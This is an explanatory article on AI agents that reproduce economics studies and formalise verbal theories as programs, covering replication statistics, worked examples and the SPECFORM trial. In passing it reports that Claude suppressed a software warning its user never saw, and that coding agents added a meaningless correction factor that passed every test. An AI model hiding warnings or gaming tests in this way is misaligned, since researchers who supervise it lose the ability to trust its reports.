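# AI systems that turn published theories into computational models and reproduce economics studies

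## What it means to reproduce a study or formalise a theory

Reproducing a study means obtaining its published results again from the data behind them. Formalising a theory means restating it from words into equations or a program, so that it produces definite predictions. Both are slow work for people, and since 2025 researchers have tried giving them to AI systems. In some of these trials, the AI wrote complete papers.

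In 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes a newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper and its data archive and asked it to reproduce the findings. By his account in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, the model sorted through the files, translated the paper's statistical code into another programming language and reported a successful reproduction, which his spot checks confirmed. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, started from theories instead. Each request gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-4.1 a short verbal account of a cognitive process and required a program of 11 equations in return.

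### Agents, scaffolds and replication packages

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that can open files, write and run code, read the output and continue until it marks the task as done. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the output (often an error message) to the text that the model reads next. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are scaffolds. A test result measures the model and scaffold together, since the same model can do better or worse with different tools.

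Very little of an agent's work in reproducing a study is economics. Alizadeh and colleagues list that work as interpreting code, installing the software that the code depends on, debugging, and running the analysis from start to finish.

The agent usually works on a replication package: the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a published article. Some packages include the raw data, such as a survey as the statistics office released it, and the code that cleans it. Others include only the cleaned file, produced after the authors merged, recoded and dropped records, so nobody else can check those steps.

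### Five checks on one invented study

Suppose an employment office ran a training course in 2015, and two economists want to know whether it raised pay. They have records on 4,000 people, of whom 1,200 took the course. They fit a regression, which compares the 2018 wages of people who took the course with those of people who did not but who resemble them in age, schooling and earlier pay:

log(wage) = a + b × course + c × age + d × schooling + e × earlier wage + error

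The variable "course" is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for everyone else, so b measures the gain in pay. The economists report b = 0.08, or roughly 8% higher pay, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimate is more than 1.96 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the course did nothing, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero less than one time in twenty.

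Computational reproduction means obtaining the published results again from the paper's own data and code. Suppose a paper reports an estimate of 0.08, but another researcher runs its script and gets 0.06. This difference between the published number and the reproduced one is called a discrepancy. Perhaps someone mistyped the table or made it with an older version of the script. But a reproduction can also match the published number when the code contains an error. If the script merges two files so that everyone with two jobs appears twice, rerunning it duplicates the same people and gives 0.08 again.

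To catch that, someone has to read the code closely or reimplement the analysis, which means writing new code from the paper's description and running it on the original data. The economists wrote that they kept one record per person, so the newcomer's code does the same, and b comes out at 0.06. It is still unclear who made the mistake, or whether anyone did. The article may never have specified which wage to use for a person with two jobs. This is called underspecification, where the text leaves open a choice that anyone writing the code must make. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether methods sections are detailed enough for reimplementation, even though publications, not code, are supposed to communicate research.

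A robustness check changes a reasonable analytical choice to see whether the result holds. The checker might leave out people over 60, or use monthly pay instead of hourly pay. If b falls to 0.01 without the over-60s, the finding depended on a small group of older workers. No such change can correct the result if the people who signed up for the course were more driven to begin with, because the records don't measure drive.

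Replication with new data tests the published claim on data that the original study did not use, such as the records of a course in another town. Only this check, of the five, can show that the first result was an accident of those 4,000 people. A failed replication is hard to interpret, since the second town may have had worse teachers. A successful one can also mislead, because if driven people sign up there too, the second study repeats the first one's mistake and appears to confirm its result.

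Finally, an extension is an analysis that the original article did not contain, such as wages in 2023 or whether people kept their jobs. It can be the most interesting result, but it is a weak test of the original claim, because the gain could have vanished by 2023 even if the figure for 2018 is right. An extension that starts from the duplicated records is also affected by the duplicates.

### The replication crisis

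During the 2010s psychologists discovered that many published findings, some apparently well established, did not reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. This became known as the replication crisis. For example, a 2008 experiment had found that people who briefly held a cup of hot coffee then rated another person as "warmer" than did people who had held a cold one. Later attempts to repeat the experiment did not find this effect. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported that many of its attempts to repeat 100 published studies had failed. The usual explanations were small samples, researchers trying several analyses until one reached significance, and journals' preference for positive findings.

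Rerunning the original code does not solve this problem. If the people who got the hot coffee happened to be generous raters, their ratings are still in the data, and the same analysis will find the same effect every time. Readers of One Useful Thing raised this objection when Mollick suggested that large-scale AI reproductions could partly resolve the replication crisis. They said the crisis concerned new experiments, while Claude had worked on old data. Mollick had asked the model to "replicate" the findings but got a computational reproduction, and he added a footnote on the difference. The objection seems right, but the work still has some use, as one of the objectors also said, because it can find real errors, such as a wrong merge or a mislabelled variable, without a new experiment.

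### How often people succeed

To judge an agent's score, we need to know how published papers fare when people check them. The best recent figures for economics and political science come from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). The Institute for Replication led the project, which covers 79 economics articles and 31 political science articles from 2022 and 2023, drawn from twelve leading journals.

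The articles are not a random sample. The institute's board of editors recommended some of the checkers as suited to particular studies. Others took part in "replication games". The organisers grouped researchers from the same subfield into small teams and, about three weeks before the event, sent each team a shortlist of about five papers on average. Most teams chose a paper themselves. About 45% gave the methods as a reason for their choice and 36% the journal, while only 3.6% chose a paper because they doubted its main results. Although the games lasted one day, teams worked on a paper for 13 days on average.

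With the original data and code, the teams could reproduce the published results 85% of the time. In the other 15%, some data or code was missing, the code did not run, or it gave inconsistent results. The checkers fixed broken file paths and missing software packages and did not count them as failures. An AI agent tested on a study with missing data or code may be right to report failure.

The robustness checks, in which the teams changed an analytical choice, went less well. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction (71% in economics, 78% in political science). This share varied a lot by the choice changed, from 78% with a different measure of the main explanatory variable to only 45% with a different measure of the outcome, though the 45% is based on just 96 reanalyses. The median reanalysis found an effect 99% as large as the published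 one.

Some teams also brought in new data, and 87% of significant results held in those tests, compared with between 50% and 66% in earlier projects that repeated experiments in psychology and the social sciences. The higher rate does not show that economics escaped the replication crisis. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the articles they examined are recent and mostly use existing data instead of experiments, and "new data" could mean a later wave of the same survey, which is an easier test than a new experiment on different people.

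They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial ones such as broken paths. Not all of these errors affected the conclusions, but some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a treatment variable mislabelled for many or all of the people in the data. An article can pass computational reproduction and still contain errors like these.

Brodeur and colleagues write that their sample might give an "optimistic upper bound" on reproducibility. All twelve journals require authors to share data and code, unlike many journals in both fields, and most of the twelve have someone run the code before publication. Papers with publicly available data are also over-represented. Nearly every package contained cleaned data and working material for the results, but only a minority included the raw data and all the cleaning code, so the count of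 coding errors is probably too low. The robustness figure may also be too high, since teams with more experience found fewer robust results, most likely because they were better at spotting weak ones.

### Why turn a theory into a program

Someone who reproduces a study has published numbers to try to match, but someone who formalises a theory often has only prose and has to decide what it commits its author to.

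The case for formalising theories comes largely from psychology. Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* (2021), distinguish three things that researchers tend to conflate: the theory in words, the specification (a formal description, for example in mathematics) and the implementation (code that runs). Their example is a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. The theory in words is that a good deal is the one with the most food, and many people feel that two pizzas must be more than one. The specification treats each pizza as a circle and compares the total areas. The pair comes to about 226 square inches and the single pizza to about 254, so the offer is a bad deal.

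Writing the code then showed that the first formula assumed all the pizzas in an order were the same size, since it multiplied the area of one pizza by the number of pizzas. Guest and Martin changed the specification to a sum over individual pizzas, but the verbal theory stayed the same. That theory also left "food" undefined, and people who agreed on the wording had different models in mind. For someone who mainly wants crust, the answer reverses, because the two small pizzas have about 75 inches of edge and the large one has 57.

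Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, connect this vagueness to the replication crisis. The coffee experiment belongs to a family of studies on the idea that bodily sensations activate related abstract concepts. That idea suggests thousands of possible experiments without implying that any particular one must work, so a failed experiment never counts against it. They illustrate the problem with invented but plausible numbers. If 6 in 100 hypotheses of this loose kind are true, experiments that detect a true effect 80% of the time will find about 5 of the 6. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they will also report about 5 of the 94 effects that do not exist, so about half the discoveries are false. If the theory strictly implies its hypotheses, and 60 in 100 are true, the same experiments yield 48 true discoveries and 2 false ones.

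The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued that a formal model is less likely to be true than a vague theory because it makes many specific assumptions, all of which must hold. Oberauer and Lewandowsky reply that several rival models often imply the same hypothesis, so the hypothesis can be quite probable even if each model is not. This answers the objection as it applies to hypotheses, but it also means that a successful test may not show which model is right.

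Formalising a theory can also show that a theorist was wrong about what it predicts. In one scenario, a researcher predicts an effect, preregisters the prediction and then finds the effect. A colleague later turns the theory's assumptions into a simulation that cannot produce the effect, so the finding that seemed to support the theory now counts against it.

Modellers still have some free choices when a theory is expressed in equations. Some theories of visual memory hold that a fixed pool of storage units is shared among the objects a person remembers. These theories imply mathematically that precision falls with the square root of the number of objects. Some modellers estimated the exponent in this relationship from the data instead of fixing it at one half. This improved the fit, but the curve no longer followed from the theory.

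Much of this work has gone undone because it takes so much effort. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* describes turning words into equations, and equations into code, as a bottleneck that limits which models neuroscientists explore. Language models make the translation easy enough to repeat hundreds of times, a practice that Panossian (2026) calls scientific autoformalization in *Transformed in Translation*. He also warns that code can run without settling which model of the theory someone has built. To program a theory in which feedback makes a mental state persist, for example, a person or machine must still decide what persists, how the feedback acts and what happens when the state reaches its limit.

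## How a language model turns a written theory into a running model

Suppose a theory of working life contains the sentence "support softens the effect of stress on performance". It seems clear enough. But a program has to calculate how well someone performs at each level of stress, with and without support, and the sentence contains no numbers and no equation. Here are two equations that fit it, with y for performance, s for stress and u for support:

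- Model A: y = 10 − 2s(1 − 0.5u)
- Model B: y = 10 − 2 · max(0, s − u)

Without support (u = 0), both come to y = 10 − 2s, so each unit of stress costs two points of performance. In model A, one unit of support halves that cost. In model B, it cancels one unit of stress completely and does nothing about the rest. ("Max" picks the larger of two numbers, so that surplus support doesn't count as negative stress.)

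When stress rises from 1 to 3, people without support lose four points in either model. People with one unit of support lose two points in model A, from 9 to 7, but four in model B, from 10 to 6. A psychologist would normally test whether support softens the effect of stress by checking whether supported people lose less than unsupported people as stress rises. If model B is true, both groups lose the same amount between these two levels, and the psychologist might wrongly conclude that support doesn't soften the effect.

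A language model can write equations like these in a single reply, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 did in Panossian's trial. The reply doesn't include the alternatives the model could have chosen, so users can question the choices only if they know where to look for them.

### The choices between a sentence and a program

A language model first has to identify the theory's concepts and what they mean. "Stress" could mean the demands of a job or the feeling of being overwhelmed by them, and "support" could mean help that people received or help they believe they could get. In a longer text, the most likely error is leaving something out. For example, the author might add, ten pages after introducing support, that it only helps people who asked for it. A program that omits this condition would still run without a warning.

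Each concept then becomes a variable with a scale. Support might be either present or absent (1 or 0), or it might be a score from 0 to 10. The choice of scale matters a lot in Model B, which subtracts support from stress as if one unit of each were equal. Model A breaks down if someone enters a support score of 3, a problem that tests using only 0 and 1 would miss. The penalty for stress becomes negative, so stress improves performance, and a person with a stress level of 2 scores 12.

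The next choice is which variable affects which. Perhaps support reduces stress, or perhaps poor performance causes stress. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Advancing Cognitive Science with LLMs*, describe work by Waaijers and colleagues that uses language models for this step, detecting causal relations in text (among psychiatric symptoms, for example) and building causal models from them. A misplaced relation can be hard to spot in the output. Suppose a program, model C, gives supported people two extra points whatever their stress (y = 10 − 2s + 2u). Stress then lowers performance equally with or without support, so the program has left out the softening. A graph of the results still looks right because supported people do better at every level of stress.

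Even when the relations are in the right place, the writer has to choose the form of each one, and models A and B differ in the forms they use. The table shows performance in all three models when support is 1.

| Stress | No support | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

At a stress level of 2, all three models give 8. Models B and C give the same results at every stress level from 1 upwards, although support cancels stress in one and works independently of stress in the other. Finding out which of the two is right would require data from people with stress levels below 1.

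The next step is to set the parameters. The 10, the 2 and the 0.5 are invented, as parameter values usually have to be when the theory is in prose. An agent that builds on existing simulation software may leave some values at the software's defaults without ever choosing them. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of JutulGPT, an agent that builds and runs simulations of fluids flowing together, because the defaults introduced hidden assumptions into the models. A person or an agent can also adjust the parameters too much, trying values until the expected pattern appears, and the final code contains no trace of the failed attempts.

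If the theory is about change over time, a limit set by the programmer can be mistaken for a result. Models A, B and C give performance at one moment. Suppose the theory adds that poor performance causes more stress, and the programmer writes that each day's stress is the previous day's plus a tenth of the amount by which performance falls short of 10. Without support, stress then grows by 20% a day. From a starting value of 1, it passes 5 on the ninth day and keeps rising. If the questionnaire for stress only goes up to 5, the programmer may well cap the variable there. The simulation then ends at 5 every time, which looks like a stable state of burnout but is produced by the cap, since stress would keep rising under the equation alone.

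Panossian measured this effect on 320 programs from his trial of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1. The programs gave a response to any state but contained no rule for getting from one state to the next, so he added the rule himself, in 33 versions, and ran each for 600 updates. In versions that forced values back into the permitted range, the share of runs that got stuck at its edge rose from 29.9% to 69.4% as he increased the size of each step. These runs had stopped moving even though the programs' responses still implied a change. The choice of rule also affected how the programs compared. Rankings by how reliably they settled were almost unrelated from one rule to another, with a median correlation of 0.05. Rankings by the size of the final state were much more consistent, with a median correlation of 0.73.

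Finally, someone compares the output with the theory. A natural test of the support program is whether supported people perform better than unsupported ones at a stress level of 3. They do in all three models (7, 6 and 6 with support, against 4 without), so even model C passes. If the agent writes both the program and its tests, both come from the same reading of the text.

More demanding tests can also miss errors. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) supervised Claude-based agents through 57 sessions of building cosmology software based on perturbation theory, a way of calculating by successive small corrections. The agents fixed most bugs on their own, but they rethought the software's design only when Nguyen supplied the physical concepts. They also added a correction factor that passed every test but had no physical meaning. A cosmologist could recognise the factor as meaningless,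 but it's hard to see who else could. Wulff and Mata conclude that experts will have to judge whether theories formalised by language models are valid and useful.

### Writing the choices down

Some researchers try to make these choices visible by describing the model in a standard format before writing the code. In agent-based modelling, where many simulated individuals follow rules and interact, the usual format is ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). Its 2020 version moved from verbal rules to equations because Grimm and colleagues argued that other people could not rebuild a model from a description in ordinary language.

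YuLan-OneSim automates this process by turning a description in ordinary language into an ODD document, and then turning the document into code. Its developers have applied it to 50 social-science scenarios in which language models play the simulated people. *ODD+LLM* (2026) points out that these documents specify the types of individual and how they interact, but not which language model plays them or how the program reads the model's answers. Those details come later, from code templates and settings.

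*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends reading through the code after every change and treating anything a language model wrote as a first draft, because a small programming mistake can cause undetected errors in the results. Reading the code would catch a reversed sign, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between models A and B, since each correctly implements one reading of the sentence.

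### The shortage of documented papers

There are few documented preprints in which a language model did most of the writing and also implemented a named theory from the literature. The obvious place to look is Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference that required AI authors. All 48 accepted papers listed an AI model first, according to the organisers' report, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). The organisers also describe hallucinations and errors that people had to correct. Judging by the titles on Agents4Science's *Conference Recording* (2025) page, none of the 48 clearly implements a published theory. The nearest is Zach Huang's paper on cumulative advantage, the idea that early success makes later success more likely. One of the three best-paper winners simulated a job market, but to study how AI agents behave in markets.

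More such papers may exist than anyone can identify. According to Agents4Science's announcement, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), almost all journals and conferences refuse to accept AI as an author, which gives researchers a reason to play down what it did. In *Claude the scientist(?)*, mikexcohen explains that Claude wrote most of the text of a data-analysis paper, that the preprint server arXiv does not allow AI co-authors, and that it felt wrong to publish as the sole author. mikexcohen put the paper on GitHub, a code-sharing site where few people would look for a preprint.

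Physicists have been more open. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who specialises in quantum field theory, supervised Claude through a calculation and a paper. In *Vibe physics*, he concludes that the right prompts can get Claude to do frontier science, but that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet". Another physicist, Steve Hsu, announced in 2025 that he had published the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article was about whether certain changes to quantum field theory are compatible with special relativity. In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, a colleague, superposer (2025), objected that physicists had known the answer for 35 years, and later added that the AI had also gone in the wrong direction. If the objection is right, neither Hsu's expertise nor the checks at the journal that published the paper, *Physics Letters B*,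 were enough to catch the problem.

### Two theories of how a fly navigates

*Simulating Connectomes with Claude Code*, a post on Saarthak's personal blog, gives a much fuller account of an agent implementing published theories. It describes two fruit fly projects, each of which took about a day. Claude Code had access to a map of the fly's brain that records how many synapses, or connections, link any two neurons. The map does not record how strong each synapse is, so the modeller has to supply the strengths.

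The work took more than one prompt. Saarthak set the questions, objected to results and sometimes dictated the method, while Claude fetched the wiring data, wrote the simulations and analysed the output.

The first project concerned the fly's sense of direction. The fly's compass neurons behave as if they formed a ring, and a patch of activity on the ring, called the bump, indicates which way the fly is facing. In the ring attractor theory, the connections between the neurons sustain the bump after the input that started it stops, and the bump can rest anywhere on the ring.

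Claude's first simulation produced two bumps of activity on opposite sides of the ring, stuck at fixed positions. Claude treated the second bump as a fault. Saarthak pointed out that paired activity was consistent with the anatomy, and Claude developed this into a theory in which pairs of positions compete and one wins. Both spent considerable time on it before they searched the literature and found a 2024 model by Biswas and colleagues that gave exact conditions on the connection strengths for the bump to rest anywhere. When Claude implemented these conditions, the fixed positions disappeared.

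That model described average firing rates. Saarthak and Claude next simulated individual neurons that fire separate spikes, and one version appeared to work. The bump survived for seconds without input, and they ran several analyses on it. Then, in a routine check, Claude injected current into neurons away from the bump and got no response. Their voltage was "NaN" (not a number), the value that software returns when a calculation has no valid result. A simulated neuron fires when its voltage exceeds a threshold, and the software evaluates "NaN exceeds the threshold" as false, so these neurons could never fire. Their silence had kept the bump in place. The software had issued a warning about the NaN in every earlier run, but Claude had suppressed it and Saarthak never saw it.

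They then found that the bump disappeared whenever all the neurons in a group had identical connections. The neurons fired almost together, and the signal faded between bursts. With the real wiring, in which every neuron has slightly different connections, the bump lasted at all eight positions they tried. Saarthak considers this the most interesting result because the irregularities in the wiring look like noise but are necessary.

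The second project simulated 24 neurons that steer the fly by comparing its heading with its goal. Claude spent more than twenty minutes guessing at parameters, but the neurons either fell silent or fired at the maximum rate. Saarthak then required a five-step procedure that began with calculating how a single neuron should respond. Claude followed it without trouble, and the simulated firing rates came within 0.7 spikes per second of the expected ones on average.

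Later, Claude reported that 87% of the synapses among the steering neurons connected a neuron to itself, and explained how this would help each neuron sustain its own activity. Saarthak knew from experience that such self-connections are an artefact of the software that detects synapses in brain images. Claude could also have found the mistake by arithmetic, since by its own figures a single spike would make the neuron fire again immediately, and keep firing endlessly.

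Saarthak did the checking, and none of the theorists behind the models appears to have taken part. The post is one person's account and can only include the errors that someone noticed. Claude gave detailed, plausible explanations for two of the three serious errors, and none of the three stopped the program from running. Saarthak also doubts that the method would work as well on less familiar circuits, where the person in charge knows too little to recognise a wrong answer.

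### Restating a theory or testing it

Model A is certain to show supported people losing less as stress rises, because the programmer typed 0.5 into the equation. Its output follows from the theory's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real people. Running the model can still show that the theorist was wrong about what the theory predicts.

A simulation starts to test a theory when something the theorist did not choose could make it fail. Saarthak's steering project includes one simulation that does not meet this standard and one that does. Earlier models predicted that the steering signal follows a sine curve, rising and falling smoothly as the fly turns away from its goal. Claude built one version with smooth, idealised connections that already had the shape of a sine curve, so the output was a sine curve too. The other version used the real synapse counts, which vary about sevenfold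 from one input to the next and could have distorted the curve beyond recognition. The output still followed a sine curve, at about half the height and shifted by 23 degrees. This second version did test the theory, but narrowly. The modelled pathway provides only 2% of the synapses on the steering neurons, so the result shows that the pathway could produce the signal, but not that a living fly steers this way.

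The compass result is harder to judge. The simulation could fail, because the version with identical connections failed at all five group sizes Claude tried. But the version with real wiring also failed at first, and worked only after Claude searched for suitable connection strengths. Even then, its neurons fired 250 to 300 times a second, while real neurons typically fire 20 to 80 times. Saarthak attributes the high rates to the simplified neurons. That may be right, but it is still unclear whether a more realistic version would work.

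To test the theory about support, someone would have to measure real people at stress levels of 1 and 3, and ideally also at 0 to distinguish model B from model C. If the modeller fixes the numbers in advance, a fall of four points among supported people would count against model A, and a fall of two would count against model B. If the modeller may change the 0.5 after seeing the data, model A can fit any fall between zero and four points, which makes the test much weaker. An agent can design this experiment in minutes, but people still have to take part in it, even if an AI system recruits them online.

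### The dispute in The Transmitter

Neuroscientists disagree about whether faster model-building is good for their field. In an essay in The Transmitter, a modeller named DePasquale made the case for it, starting from an argument that Larry Abbott made almost two decades ago. Abbott thought theorists could formulate and reject models much faster than laboratories could run experiments, so bad ideas would be discarded before anyone spent money on them. DePasquale thinks slow coding prevented this, because theorists left ideas in notebooks or preferred simple models they could build quickly. With agents, they can try many more ideas, including complicated ones, and throw most of them away.

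DePasquale also expects that experimentalists will need only an afternoon to fit models that once required months of a specialist's help, and that AI systems will search through millions of candidate models on their own. Some of what they find will be spurious, as happened with the spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light. In the 1860s it led scientists to announce new elements that included helium but also coronium, which does not exist and took decades to rule out.

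One of the seven neuroscientists who responded thinks this leaves out the main risk. Code from a language model can appear to test a modeller's idea while containing errors or assumptions that don't show in the output, and the respondent says this happens very regularly. Researchers already choose the wrong statistical test because software makes it so easy, and similar mistakes could become much more common with models. Letting the AI iterate without a person would make the problem worse. Yet an article summarised on The Transmitter's *Modeling* page recommends turning the question into checkable proposals, setting up automatic scoring and letting the AI iterate. That seems reasonable where the score captures what the researcher cares about, but Nguyen's correction factor would have scored perfectly even though it was meaningless.

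Another respondent, who runs a laboratory, has bought Claude subscriptions for all its members and reports faster and better work. Meetings with trainees are now less about debugging and more about ideas, and trainees learn to evaluate science more critically when the AI makes a mistake. They can only learn this from mistakes that somebody finds. A check that nobody expected to matter revealed the broken neurons in Saarthak's simulation.

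Both sides worry about understanding. DePasquale accepts that theorists discover gaps in their own reasoning when they build a model piece by piece, and fears that trainees who skip this will never know their models well. The respondent who warned of hidden errors says that established scientists face the same problem, and that the field already rewards people for producing models when it should reward understanding. This concern bears directly on Abbott's argument that equations "force a model to be precise, complete, and self-consistent", because they force this on whoever has to fill the gaps. If a language model fills them, the equations are just as complete, but the theorist may never learn that there was a choice between model A and model B. Mollick described a similar experience with Claude 5 Fable in One Useful Thing, writing that it made "hundreds of small choices I never get a vote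 on".

Earlier attempts to bring modelling to more psychologists relied on conversation between people. *Practicing Theory Building in a Many Modelers Hackathon* describes a three-hour session in 2021 in which mixed teams of modellers and non-modellers formalised a theory. The reported benefit was mostly greater enthusiasm for modelling, which is little evidence of the models' quality. But a modeller in such a team can ask a psychologist whether support halves the effect of stress or cancels part of it. An agent could also ask such questions before writing any code, if the user or the scaffold prompted it to.

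Several respondents also expect a flood of models. One warns that language models will help people develop any idea "regardless of merit" and convince themselves they have made a breakthrough. Another says that if neuroscientists had all the brain models they wanted, they would need stricter ways of deciding which ones are useful. The flood could also do some good. If anyone can produce a model in support of any idea, the existence of a model will no longer impress people, and researchers may have to think harder about why they build them.

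Whether DePasquale's hope comes true depends on how much of the work of rejecting models speeds up along with the work of building them. Some of it clearly does. Saarthak and Claude ran five group sizes in one experiment and ruled out the explanation that the bump died because the groups of neurons were too small. Other models can be ruled out only with new measurements, which coding agents do not make much cheaper. An agent could write models A, B and C in under a minute, but none of them could be ruled out until someone measured people at the right levels of stress. One respondent suggests that AI could also search the published experiments, which would partly address this by letting theorists check a model against many earlier results instead of the one dataset they happen to know.

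## Whether repeated attempts produce the same model of a theory

Human modellers disagree about how to program a theory. Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour (1991) holds that people form an intention from their attitudes, social norms and how much control they believe they have, and then act on it. *One Theory* (Muelder and Filatova, 2018) compared three versions of the theory in a simulation of 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen, who decide every six months for 15 years whether to install solar panels. Muelder and Filatova wrote one version and adapted the others from models by Schwarz and Ernst and by Rai and Robinson. All three used the same data and the same four considerations: payback time, carbon savings, comfort and how many neighbours have panels.

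The versions differ in what "control" does and in how a household makes its final choice.

| Version | Control | Final choice | Adoption, payback known | Adoption, payback often misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muelder and Filatova | An affordability barrier, partly random | The better of panels and no panels | 91% | 91% |
| Schwarz and Ernst | Part of the panels' appeal | The better of panels and no panels | 75% | 77% |
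| Rai and Robinson | A barrier that compares income with payback | Panels, if their appeal exceeds a set threshold | 58% | 98% |

Chance explains almost none of the gap between 58% and 91%, because 50 runs of the same version had a standard deviation of under half a percentage point. Some of the gap may come from parameter values. Changing the income threshold in the Rai and Robinson version altered its results by almost 97%, while similar changes altered the results of the other two versions by at most 14% and 25%.

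The results in the last column matter for policy. When Muelder and Filatova let 55% of households misjudge the payback, adoption changed little in two versions but rose by 40 percentage points in the third. A council that relied on the third version would conclude that informing people about solar panels reduces adoption. The rise may be partly because households draw a new error every half-year and only have to pass the barrier once. Muelder and Filatova did not try to establish which version is correct.

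### The SPECFORM trial

Few theories have three or more published programs to compare, but a language model can write hundreds for a single theory. Panossian's SPECFORM trial, reported in August 2026, tested whether GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 write more similar programs when the theory is given as labelled instructions instead of prose.

The trial used five theories of how people handle evidence:

- Source monitoring: people work out where a memory or belief came from.
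- Comparator processing: they compare what they predicted with what happened.
- Precision weighting: they give more weight to reliable evidence.
- Circular inference: they count the same evidence more than once.
- Decision threshold: they gather evidence until they have enough to stop.

Panossian reduced each theory to five statements. He classified only 2 of the 25 statements as expressing a relationship central to the cited literature. Another 14 connect a broad idea to the trial's variables, and he designed the other 9 to make the theories differ from one another. The trial therefore tested texts inspired by published theories more than the theories themselves.

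In the prose format, each statement was a sentence of the form "With [hold], if we [change], then [response]". The other format put the same three phrases on separate lines, labelled as what to hold fixed, what to change and which direction the response must take. Each of the two language models translated each of the five theories 16 times in each format, producing 320 programs in total. Each request started afresh and left out the theory's name. An equation could have at most six terms, chosen from a list of 823.

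Panossian fixed the analysis on 4 August 2026, including the pass marks and the sentence he could publish under each outcome, and timestamped it cryptographically. Almost two hours later, a public random-number service run by the US standards agency NIST produced the 16 random bits that assigned the formats, one bit for each batch of 20 requests, so he could not have fitted the analysis to them. He had abandoned three earlier attempts, by his account before reading any results.

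### Measuring agreement between two programs

Two programs can contain different equations and still behave alike, so the trial compared behaviour. The evaluation software changed an input and recorded how each program's outputs changed.

Suppose that more reliable evidence makes GPT-5.4's program raise belief by 0.6 and GPT-4.1's program raise it by 0.2. The gap is 0.4. Squaring it and halving the result gives a distance of 0.08. With the labelled lines, the programs raise belief by 0.5 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.02. The measure of improvement, M, is the difference between the two distances divided by their average:

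M = 2 × (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.08 + 0.02) = 1.2

M is 0 if the format makes no difference, 2 if the labelled lines remove the distance between the programs completely, and negative if they increase it. The pass mark of 0.15 corresponds to a fall in distance of about 14%. The real calculation used ten changes, eight groups of outputs and all five theories.

Two programs that both ignore reliability would have a distance of 0, which counts as perfect agreement. Partly for this reason, the trial needed a second measure, G, to show whether programs for the same theory are closer than programs for different theories. G is the share of comparisons in which the same-theory pair was closer. If GPT-5.4's source-monitoring program were 0.02 from GPT-4.1's source-monitoring program but only 0.01 from GPT-4.1's circular-inference program, that comparison would not count toward G. Each batch had 40 comparisons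 for each format. Chance would produce a G of about 0.5, and the pass mark was 0.80.

### What the trial found

Panossian calculated everything twice, once from the raw size of each response and once from its rank. Using ranks limits the influence of a few very large responses. The table gives the values of G for the labelled lines.

| What the software changed | M, raw | M, ranked | G, raw | G, ranked |
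|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.03 (p = 0.40) | −0.04 (p = 0.85) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Two inputs together | 0.52 (p = 0.001) | 0.07 (p = 0.03) | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The labelled lines did not help when the software changed one input, but the programs came closer when it changed two to see whether the effect of one depended on the other. The p-value of 0.001 means that only 82 of the 65,536 possible ways of assigning the formats would have produced an M at least as large. This was the only one of 20 tests that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

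The size of the improvement is unclear because one calculation gives an M of 0.52, a fall in distance of about 41%, and the other gives 0.07, a fall of about 7%. The raw result held up when Panossian removed the batch with the largest effect (p = 0.0025), but the ranked result did not (p = 0.057). His rule required M to reach 0.15 in both calculations, so even this result failed. The trial met 19 of its 108 criteria, and he reported that the hypothesis was not supported.

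G is more informative about whether repeated attempts produce the same model. GPT-5.4's program for a theory was no more likely to resemble GPT-4.1's program for the same theory than GPT-4.1's program for a different theory. The format changed G by at most 0.05.

The measurements may partly explain this result. For each output, between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses were exactly zero, so the changes usually had no effect on the programs' outputs. Ties also counted as losses in G. The trial had no positive control, such as a text so precise that both language models would have to write the same program, so it is hard to know whether the labelled lines had no effect or the measures were too insensitive to detect one. There were also only 16 independent batches, regardless of how many programs each contained.

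### Two stages of uncertainty

Panossian reanalysed the same 320 programs in *Transformed in Translation* (September 2026), which separates two stages of building a model. A language model first writes the equations, and a modeller then adds the update rule.

At the first stage, the program depends on the language model that wrote it as well as on the theory. Panossian trained a classifier on three-quarters of the batches of programs and tested it on the rest, rotating until every batch had been tested. The classifier identified the right theory 78.8% of the time (20% by chance) and the right language model 96.3% of the time (50% by chance).

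The 78.8% is consistent with the chance-level G because a classifier can identify the theory behind a program even if programs from the same theory don't behave alike. The classifier could use a program's size, such as its number of terms, and size alone identified the theory 75.6% of the time. It was also trained on labelled examples from both language models, so it could learn how each one usually handled a theory even if they handled it differently.

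Panossian also measured how much of the variation in the programs' behaviour each factor explained. On average, the theory explained 7.6%, the language model 6.9% and the batch 4.4%. The remaining 81.2% includes differences between repeated requests and any effect of the format. Neither analysis directly measured how much the programs differed when the same language model was given the same text repeatedly.

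The second stage adds uncertainty even if everyone accepts the equations. The previous section described how Panossian's 33 update rules reordered the programs by how reliably they settled. Some of those rules include a "leak" that pulls the state back towards its starting point:

next state = state + h × response − λ × (state − starting state)

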